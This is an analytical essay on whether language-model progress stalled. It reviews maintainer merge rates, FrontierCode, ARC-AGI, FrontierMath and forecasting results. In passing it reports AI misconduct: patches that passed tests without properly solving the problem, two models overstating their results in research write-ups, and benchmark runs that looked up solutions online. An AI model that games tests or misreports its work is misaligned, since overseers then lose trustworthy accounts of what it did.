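
Maintainers approved far more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 then passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet approval hardly rose. On many tasks where the earlier model's patches had failed the tests, Opus 4's patches worked but were badly written. The main change from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better code quality.

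The rate at which maintainers approve patches shows almost none of the improvement between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. A patch that only needs tidying can be counted as a rejection, just like one that doesn't work at all, even though it leaves less work for whoever has to finish it.

Some of the rejected patches would have failed a better test. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that stronger tests reject 18.6% of SWE-bench patches that had passed the original ones (2,682 of 14,446). If the same share of the patches in METR's study was wrong and maintainers approved the rest at the human rate of 68%, they would have approved about 55% of the patches that passed. They approved about 38%, so weak tests probably explain less than half of the shortfall from the human rate. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different sets of agents.

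### A line, a step or no change

The Entropic Thoughts analyst looked only at the approval rates and saw a step up near the end of 2024, with no change after that. To support this, the analyst compared three descriptions of the five models' rates with leave-one-out testing. This means leaving out one model, fitting a description to the other four, and predicting the missing model's approval rate. The analyst did this for each model and averaged the squared errors, where a lower average is better.

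| Description | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| Step, then constant | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

Entropic Thoughts concluded that merge rates had not increased since early 2025. But the description that did best was a constant merge rate over the whole period, which would mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The post contradicts this by describing a step up between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later models.

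The result for the step is also unreliable, because only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before the step. When the test leaves that model out, no data remain for estimating the earlier level, so the error depends on how the analyst chooses a value for it.

### Why a constant can win while models improve

With so few data points, a description can predict better just because it is simple. The constant is just the average of the other four rates, which smooths out much of their noise. The line also needs a slope, which is hard to estimate from four noisy points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes this harder because it came out eight months before any other model in the study. When it is the hidden model, the analyst has to fit a line to four models released within seven months and extend it back another eight. Noise of a few points in the rates can tilt that line enough to make its prediction badly wrong.

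Suppose that approval really rises by g points a year and that each model's measured rate has a standard error of s points. With METR's five release dates, the expected squared errors are

constant: 1.25 × s² + 0.31 × g²

line: 2.4 × s²

The constant does worse as growth gets faster, because it ignores growth. The line's error doesn't depend on growth at all, but more than half of it comes from predicting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An approval rate of 21% on 95 tasks has a standard error of 4.2 points, which becomes about 6 after normalisation. With s = 6, the expected errors, written as in the post, are:

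| True gain per year | Constant | Line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.0045 | 0.0086 |
| 5 points | 0.0053 | 0.0086 |
| 10 points | 0.0076 | 0.0086 |
| 15 points | 0.0115 | 0.0086 |
| 20 points | 0.0169 | 0.0086 |

The constant therefore does better on average unless approval rises by more than about 12 percentage points a year, and by chance it can do better even when growth is faster. This result shows that five data points are too few to estimate the slope reliably, not that the slope is zero.

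### How much growth the data could hide

The spread of the release dates determines how precisely anyone can estimate the yearly gain:

standard error of yearly gain = s / √(sum of squared distances of the dates from their average)

For all five models, the square root is almost exactly one year, so the standard error is about 6 points. METR's line for normalised approval rises by about 18 points a year (28 minus 9.6), or three standard errors. This is good evidence that approval grew after mid-2024. However, most of that evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low rate, so the data fit a single step as well as steady growth.

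The disputed period covers the last four models, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For these models the square root is only 0.45 years, so the standard error rises to about 13 points a year. Even if their approval rates looked flat, a true gain or decline of up to about 26 points a year would be within the usual margin of error. Their automatic scores rose by about 20 points a year. Approval could have risen just as fast, and METR's data would probably not have shown it.

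This overstates the noise a little, because all the models attempted the same tasks, so some errors cancel. Even if that cut the standard error by a third, a gain of 17 or 18 points a year could still go undetected.

The four models also span only seven months. The rest of the "over a year" in the post's conclusion falls after September 2025, and METR had no data for that period. Entropic Thoughts concedes in a postscript that newer models may have brought a clear step up, but notes that people made similar claims throughout 2025. In the newsletter *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), the blogger admits to being pessimistic about data and treating a slight upward trend as no trend. This is a reasonable way to avoid false discoveries, but it makes "no trend" a weak finding.

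### Objections to the choice of models

A reader of a forum copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the study mixes mid-sized models with flagships. Three of the five models are from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet class, and the reader thought that using only flagships would have shown a clearer trend.

The label matters less than it seems to, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed more tests than either Opus 4 or GPT-5. METR also repeated its analysis with only the models that were state of the art when they came out, which meant dropping GPT-5. The difference in growth between test pass rates and maintainer approval rates shrank from 9.6 points a year to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. So the finding that approval grows more slowly depends heavily on one model. The gap between the two rates themselves hardly changed, at 20.6 points.

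Results for individual projects vary even more. In Sphinx and pytest, approval grew over 20 points a year slower than the automatic score, while in scikit-learn it grew 12 points a year faster. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so each trend may partly reflect one person's taste.

The reader who wanted consistent flagships also objected that the study ends before the releases of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many programmers noticed a jump in capability. Willison's "invisible capability line" dates from the same months. The omission is a strong objection to the claim that models had not improved by March 2026, but it doesn't affect the claim about the seven months METR covered.

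METR emphasises a different limitation, that each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The study also used a single harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it. One forum reader thought harnesses had improved more steadily than the models. If so, AI programming could have improved for users during 2025 in a way this study could not detect.

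### What the rejections say about the three explanations

METR says it is not claiming a capability limitation, and expects that better prompts and more help in using the models could solve many of the remaining problems. Its results support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released four months after Opus 4, wrote better code. METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic's models, although it passed about as many tests. If all language models had reached the same true limit on code quality, models with similar test results shouldn't differ so much.

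That difference is easier to explain by how the developers trained their models. If graders checked only whether code passed tests, its quality would lag behind its correctness, as it did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. METR raised this possibility in August 2025. It had seen models make decent progress towards the less measurable goals and thought performance on these might be improving at a similar pace, from a lower starting point. The maintainers' data are too noisy to confirm or refute that, and they can't show what a developer would gain by training directly for code quality.

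The gap in level fits the task-mix explanation, since SWE-bench Verified tests only part of what a maintainer wants. How much this matters depends on the user. One forum reader merges everything AI writes for a one-person project and fixes problems later. The automatic score may be the better guide for that reader, but it clearly overstates how useful the model would be to a scikit-learn maintainer.

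### Merge and review data on 2026 models

Repeating the study with newer models is the obvious way to settle the dispute, but METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller research reports, included no such repeat as of mid-November 2026. Other researchers have studied related questions.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6, one of the models that the forum reader said METR had missed. Under the same conditions, Opus 4.6 solved 133 of 300 SWE-bench tasks and Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 tasks that both solved, two programs that scan code for security and maintenance problems found no consistent difference between their patches. Two DeepSeek models gave a similar result.

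These results are weak evidence of a plateau in quality. Most of the differences between paired patches were exactly zero, which suggests that the scanners rarely detect any problems in small fixes. They also can't check most of what a maintainer might dislike, such as an awkward design. Even if quality was unchanged, approvals should still have risen. Opus 4.6 solves 23% more tasks, so it would get 23% more patches approved if maintainers approved the same share of working patches from both models.

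Merge rates from real projects are plentiful but hard to use. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the AI agents' proposals it studied, all of which reorganized existing code. That is far above the rates METR measured, but people choose which proposals to submit and can revise them first. Many of the merged changes also triggered new warnings from an automatic quality checker, so merged code isn't necessarily of high quality.

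Whether a project merges a patch depends on more than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow software and found that how often a project had merged an agent's earlier work helped more to predict a merge than any group of measurements of the fix itself. Maintainers may also refuse AI code on principle. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found cases where they did so, and others where the only reason they gave was that a patch looked AI-generated. In most cases, they closed the proposal without comment. If more projects refused AI code on principle, merge rates could fall even while the models' code improved.

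FrontierCode is the closest substitute for a new maintainer study. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 open-source developers. The developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and listed what they would require before merging a solution. Tests, automatic checks and a language model grade each patch. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and the others get a weighted score based on the remaining criteria.

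The requirements can be strict. In one task, the model has to create a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of longer warnings but printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaves the same, but a later change to the new function would affect only the first line of those warnings. The developer who wrote the task considered this a reason not to merge the code.

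In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Some of that 20-point rise could come from changes in the new version, including changes to grading. For example, version 1.1 gives zero to a run that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Comparisons within version 1.1 avoid this problem but show smaller differences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.5% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.3%, a gap that could be partly luck with only 100 tasks.

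These scores are not merge rates, since no maintainer reviewed the individual patches. They also compare 2026 models only with one another, not with the five in METR's study, so they can't show whether approval rates stayed flat during 2025. They make it unlikely that models stopped improving at writing mergeable code in 2026, but a repeat of METR's blind review would be much better evidence.

Version 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more essential requirements. Many of these concern thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. Opus 5.5 fell to 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra to 42.8%, while most other models fell much further:

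| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

On version 1.1, SWE-2 seems nearly as good as the two leaders, but on version 2.0 it scores about half as high. A forecaster who saw only the older version could easily have concluded that the best models were all close to a limit. Cognition sells coding agents and so has an interest in the benchmark's results, but its own model, SWE-2, was among those whose scores fell the most.

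SWE-2 is also a small test of whether training can improve this kind of work. Kimi K3 had already had extensive reinforcement learning for programming, and Cognition gave it more to make SWE-2. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), this added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks, including 5.8 on FrontierCode 1.1. The gain carried over to the stricter requirements of version 2.0, where SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 6.2 points. But Cognition made both the model and the benchmark, and may have trained SWE-2 on similar tasks.

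## Do weak skills yield to training, and do the gains spread?

Extra training raised SWE-2's programming scores. If other skills are weak only because they were neglected, training should improve them too, whereas it could not improve skills at a true limit. A rising score rules out a true limit only for tasks like those on the test, so it also matters whether the gain transfers to other tasks.

Language models did badly at all of these skills in 2025 or early 2026:

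| Skill | Measure | Early result | Latest result | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a rule from a few examples | ARC-AGI-2 | about 4% (March 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | Step-by-step reasoning, practice on similar puzzles |
| Research-level mathematics with known answers | FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | Pretraining, reinforcement learning, a corrected test |
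| Working out an unfamiliar game | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (March 2026) | 100% (November 2026) | Better reasoning, memory between moves, perhaps practice |
| Forecasting world events | Gap to a team of professionals | 20 points behind (2025) | 0.26 points behind (summer 2026) | Unclear |

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some hidden change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the tests, released the set in March 2025 after checking that each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. The average human tester scored 60%. GPT-4.5, which answers without first reasoning step by step, scored zero, and the foundation estimated that a preview version of o3 would score about 4%, at $200 per puzzle. The foundation thought models were weak at giving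 symbols a meaning, combining several rules, and applying a rule differently depending on context.

ARC Prize reported that by December 2025 the best single model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. IntuitionLabs, a consulting firm's website, lists a score of 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. ARC Prize's official list of scores, *Results*, shows 95.8% for GPT-6.2.

More computation per puzzle accounts for some of this. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call the refinement loop, which repeatedly revises a candidate solution to a single puzzle, the defining theme of 2025. A system that added such a loop to Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% by December 2025, well above any model on its own.

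Training also helped. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with 24%, using a model of only 4 billion parameters, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The team trained the model on artificial puzzles they had generated, then adjusted it to each test puzzle using that puzzle's examples. Public reasoning models many times larger had scored below 10% that spring.

The foundation believes that frontier models beat its first two tests partly in the same way, whether or not their developers meant them to. A developer can have a model write and solve new puzzles, train it on the reasoning behind the solutions that a program confirms, and repeat until millions of puzzles cover nearly every kind of rule. The foundation cites as evidence Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on a puzzle it was given as a grid of numbers, with no mention of the test or any colours. The model called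 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the test assigns to those numbers. With ten colours, a random guess would get both right about once in 90 tries.

So ARC puzzles were almost certainly in Gemini's training data, which is unsurprising because the foundation publishes 1,000 of them for training. We can't tell from the colour code how much Gemini was trained on them, or how much of its score came from that training.

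### Mathematics, and a ceiling that disappeared

FrontierMath's Tier 4 had 48 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them at launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% by June. In September OpenAI announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), published that month by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

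OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the answers to 28 of the 48 problems, so its model could have memorized them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the model's scores on those problems and on the 20 that OpenAI has never seen. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the unseen problems and 25% of the others. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could be luck. The comparison can't rule out heavy training on similar mathematics. On one problem, the model apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

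Scores on the easier tiers of FrontierMath seemed to have a ceiling. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 attempted all 290 problems 32 times. It solved 29% in one run and 46% at least once across all 32. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5, so Epoch AI expected the total to stay below 50% no matter how many more runs it did. It also ran ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each, and GPT-5 solved none of them. All the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 57% of the problems, and it guessed that this total would stay below 70% even with more attempts by all of them.

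Five months later, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same tiers. Epoch AI had only claimed a ceiling for the models of October 2025, and its footnotes explain why even that was uncertain. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,024 attempts, so a hundred failures are weak evidence that it can't. A successor that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the problem in 35% of attempts. The problem seems to have gone from impossible to manageable, but the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

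Errors in the problems may explain the rest of the ceiling. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which left about 20% that seemed out of reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right. If models could get no credit for a third of the problems, none could score above 67%, which would explain a cap near 70% without any limit on the models' ability. The errors also distort the size of the later rise. If a third of the Tier 4 problems were flawed too, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was really about 57% of the sound problems.

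### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting is harder to practise because nobody can mark a forecast until the outcome is known. A developer can instead train a model on old questions, if the model's training data end before the answers were known.

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* covers a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, and 20 points a year before that. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before.

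Better models, better search for news and better ways of combining many forecasts could all have contributed to these results, which don't identify a cause. The gap has also hardly changed since spring, so a chart of it would now look flat. That is weak evidence of a limit on the models, because the outcomes of many questions depend on chance, which restricts how much even a perfect forecaster could outperform good professionals.

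### When scores fall on the next test

If practice on a test's own kind of task produced these gains, they should shrink on a test that requires the same ability in another form. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a workshop paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Paul distinguishes between taking a score to mean that model A is better than model B at this test and taking it to mean that A has the ability the test is named after.

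Paul finds good support for the first. Across 264,761 reworded questions, the models' ranking had a Kendall's tau above 0.9. Tau is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so fewer than 5% of pairs swapped. Rewording still affected some models much more than others. Two models with perfect scores differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to it.

For the second claim, Paul compares scores on older tests with scores on new ones that change the structure of the task. The best score fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. Paul treats both falls as signs that the skills behind the high scores had not generalized.

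The fall in programming scores needs no such explanation. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks than Verified. If each were equivalent to four Verified tasks in a row, with independent failures, a model that solves 93.9% of Verified tasks would solve 0.939^4 = 77.7% of Pro tasks without having lost any skill. Broken tasks, which OpenAI estimates make up about 30% of Pro, could also account for the fall. The models that did better on Verified also did better on Pro.

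The ARC fall is far too big to dismiss like that, but the two scores come from different systems, so they aren't directly comparable. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which spends a lot of computation on each question, scored 84.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The scoring changed as well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score for each level is

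level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finishes every level but needs three times as many actions as that player therefore scores 11%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%.

Even so, strict scoring can't explain a result below 1%. The foundation planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as the human. A level finished at that limit would still earn (1/5)² = 4%, so a total of 0.37% means that the model finished at most about 9% of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily, as they are in the test. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could play these games, although people had solved all 135 of them.

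### From under 1% to full marks in six months

The failure didn't last. The middle column shows scores under the foundation's standard test setup, which is the same for every developer:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
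| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Part of the early failure came from the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again after every move from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record got too long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize old material instead of losing it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

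François Chollet, who designed the first ARC test, accepted the change. He objects to software built for the benchmark, but not to general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The distinction matters because such software can hide a lack of transfer. In one test at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with the help of hand-written software and zero on an unfamiliar one.

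Memory explains only part of the gain, since scores in the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 62.7% between May and September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it had made up, and used that shorthand to plan its moves. With its memory features on, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected even models that solved the games to explore far more clumsily than people, and it admits it was wrong.

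Extra reasoning made little difference to Astra's score when the model had its own memory features. Without them, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it could do, but with them it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. Some of the failures that looked like weak planning under the standard setup were probably memory failures.

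This evidence is hard to reconcile with a true limit on learning new games, at least for games like these. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and that real situations often have neither.

### Did the models learn games, or these games?

Claude Opus 5 was the first model in the table that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credited its jump on that benchmark to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports much smaller gains on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, tying Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and Claude Fable 5, which was released six weeks earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, it was about ten points ahead of Fable 5's class of models.

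Ning looked at individual games. In one with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of this genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game may be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less. So the gains did spread to a test that Anthropic could not have trained on. Progress on unfamiliar games was real in mid-2026, but much slower than the headline benchmark suggested.

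The official results contain a second hint that puzzle skills don't come as a package:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on both sets of grid puzzles, but Sonnet scores 28 times as high on the games. GPT-5.6 beats Sonnet on the grids but scores far lower on the games. ARC Prize's list doesn't specify the setup used for each score, and the setup can change a score a lot. In the foundation's own comparison, though, changing the setup changed Astra's score by less than a factor of six. It seems a developer can bring a model close to the top on static puzzles without giving it much ability to explore.

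### Training in one field, testing in another

Researchers can study transfer more directly by training a model in one field and testing it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues first compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those with big gains in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained the same base model on mathematics in two ways. Training it to imitate written solutions often made it worse at other things, but when it learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, the gains carried over to other fields fairly well.

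Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), trained models on six kinds of problem. Mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training came from other fields. Logic puzzles, simulating what a program does, and questions about tables improved meaningfully only when the training included them. The researchers think this is because pretraining data contain plenty of the first group and little of the second.

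If that is right, reinforcement learning mostly helps a model use what it already half knows, and the help spreads as far as that knowledge does. *ARC-AGI-3* reaches a similar conclusion about the whole generation of reasoning models. They can master a field when the base model has enough knowledge of it and a program can check the answers exactly, and otherwise their reasoning is much weaker. Human reasoning, the foundation argues, doesn't depend on knowledge of the field in this way. (A doctor might disagree.)

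Both training studies used models far smaller than frontier models, which may transfer skills more broadly. Some evidence suggests that even older models generalize beyond patterns they have met. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to five models, including GPT-4o, without giving sample sentences. The rules often conflicted with ordinary usage, so copying familiar patterns would have produced wrong answers. The models shifted towards what the rules required and sometimes translated a complex passage exactly, though they kept reverting to familiar phrasing. The study tested how well models follow new instructions and didn't measure whether training one skill improves another.

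### Research ability

Several people in this debate expected developers to neglect research taste longer than any other skill. Two results about research taste from October 2026 seem to contradict each other.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-made one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

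*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn, gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, the best model that December was only about a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

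Both results are believable because the tasks differ. Choosing the next experiment well involves many small decisions, and the researcher soon learns whether each one was right. Inventing a method takes at least one good idea that isn't among the obvious options, and weeks of sensible experiments around a mediocre idea won't produce it. Greenblatt expected training on small, checkable tasks to make models better at choosing experiments, but Patel doubted that it would teach them to invent methods.

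The human baselines also differed. TasteVal compared models with experts working on assigned tasks, while Epoch AI compared them with a method already known to succeed. If researchers around the world tried 200 ideas and one worked well enough to get noticed, then each model's single project was compared with the best of 200, a test most human researchers would fail. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models that had not seen the method, so a few months of progress may explain some of the contrast.

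A test of open mathematics problems has a similar bias. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, took 68 conjectures from a well-known collection and gave each model $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra, which had just saturated Tier 4, solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. But the test included only problems that were still open in August 2026, after people had spent months using AI to solve such problems. By then, AI systems had disproved the unit distance conjecture and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The 3% is therefore a success rate, on a fixed budget, for the problems that remained.

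### Which weaknesses get a record

For the skills with a long enough record, the evidence clearly favours neglect, or at least something developers could fix, over a true limit. Scores rose from near zero to nearly full marks within six to twenty months. There is less support for the idea that models now learn whatever they need. Gains shrank on Witness, progress on grid puzzles didn't carry over to games, and in the smaller models reinforcement learning helped least where pretraining had covered least. There is also some support for the task-mix explanation, because Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small would look interchangeable on the older tests alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. That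 is a single measurement, so it can't show how quickly models are approaching the standard.

The long run of successes may also overstate how often training fixes weaknesses, because a weakness enters the record only after somebody has turned it into a benchmark, and developers then train on it. Suppose models have 100 weaknesses. People build benchmarks for 40 of them, and developers fix 36 of those. General progress fixes six of the other 60. Someone reviewing the benchmarks would conclude that 90% of weaknesses disappear with training, when the true figure is 42%. The remaining 54 unmeasured weaknesses could be neglected skills or true limits, and nobody could tell which from the benchmark record.

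The bias can initially work the other way, because designers pick tasks that current models fail. ARC Prize did this when it studied the reasoning models' mistakes before writing ARC-AGI-2. Models therefore look weaker on a new benchmark than they would on a random sample of similar tasks, and some of the rapid improvement afterwards comes from this initial bias fading.

The record leaves out learning on the job, which Dubois described as still unsolved in 2026. Of the skills named in this debate, it has improved the most slowly. ARC-AGI-3 tests a loosely related skill, learning a game over a few hundred moves, and models went from very poor at it to better than most people in half a year.

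## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from scores that rose or stalled while developers were changing many things at once. Changing one thing and measuring its effect on the flat curve would make it easier to choose between the explanations. The table lists six such changes, what each explanation predicts, and which result would leave the question open.

| Change | Task mix | True limit | Weak skill | Ambiguous result |
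|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the test or add harder items | Newer models pull ahead | Items that need the limited ability stay unsolved | Items that need the neglected skill stay unsolved | Newer models pull ahead, but only on familiar kinds of item |
| Reweight items to match real use | The curve rises | The curve stays flat, often lower down | The curve stays flat, often lower down | The change is smaller than the error in the weights |
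| Allow more attempts, better tools or more computation | No clear prediction | Failed items stay unsolved at any affordable budget | Models solve some failed items now and then | No success in a limited number of attempts |
| Train directly on the weak skill | Real work improves much more than the test score | No gain on fresh items | Clear gain on fresh items | Gain only on items that resemble the training tasks |
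| Use a larger base model | Real work improves while the test barely moves | Little gain on the hard items | Some gain, but less than from direct training | The larger model also trained on different data |
| Keep computing power fixed and apply newer training methods | The best score rises on tests closer to real use | The best score stays put | The best score rises once developers work on the skill | The best score stays put, but nobody worked on the skill |

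If the curve is still flat after reweighting, the task-mix explanation is wrong for that plateau. The true-limit explanation is wrong if models start to solve new items of the hard kind at a reasonable cost, whatever caused the improvement. The weak-skill explanation is harder to refute, but it becomes much less plausible if several developers train seriously on the skill, using different methods, and new items stay as hard as before.

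Repairing and reweighting a test are the right checks to start with, since they take few resources and anyone who can query the models can do them, though they can't separate a true limit from neglect. Reweighting means recalculating the score with the task mix of real use, but a skill common in real work may be rare on the test. If 20 items carry half the weight and a model solves 25% of them, sampling error on those items alone moves the total by about 5 points. A gain of that size could easily go unnoticed, so the tester usually has to write more items as well.

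### Unreliable or absent

A model that fails a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and use it unreliably. Researchers separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
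| 5% | 5% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 64% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that can solve a task 5% of the time looks much like one that can't solve it at all if it gets a single attempt, but over 64 attempts it is very likely to succeed at least once. A model with a 0.1% success rate will probably still fail all 64, and no number of failures can prove that the true rate is zero. After 64 straight failures, it could still plausibly be as high as 4.6%.

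The same method can distinguish models that have the same average score. Suppose two models each score 50% on a test, but one solves the same half of the tasks every time and the other solves every task half the time. If a task counts as solved when any of 64 attempts succeeds, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores almost 100%.

Allowing many attempts also makes it easier to get a right answer by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. On a four-option question, 64 random guesses would almost always include it. Coding tests are less vulnerable to guessing because a program rarely passes a good set of checks by luck.

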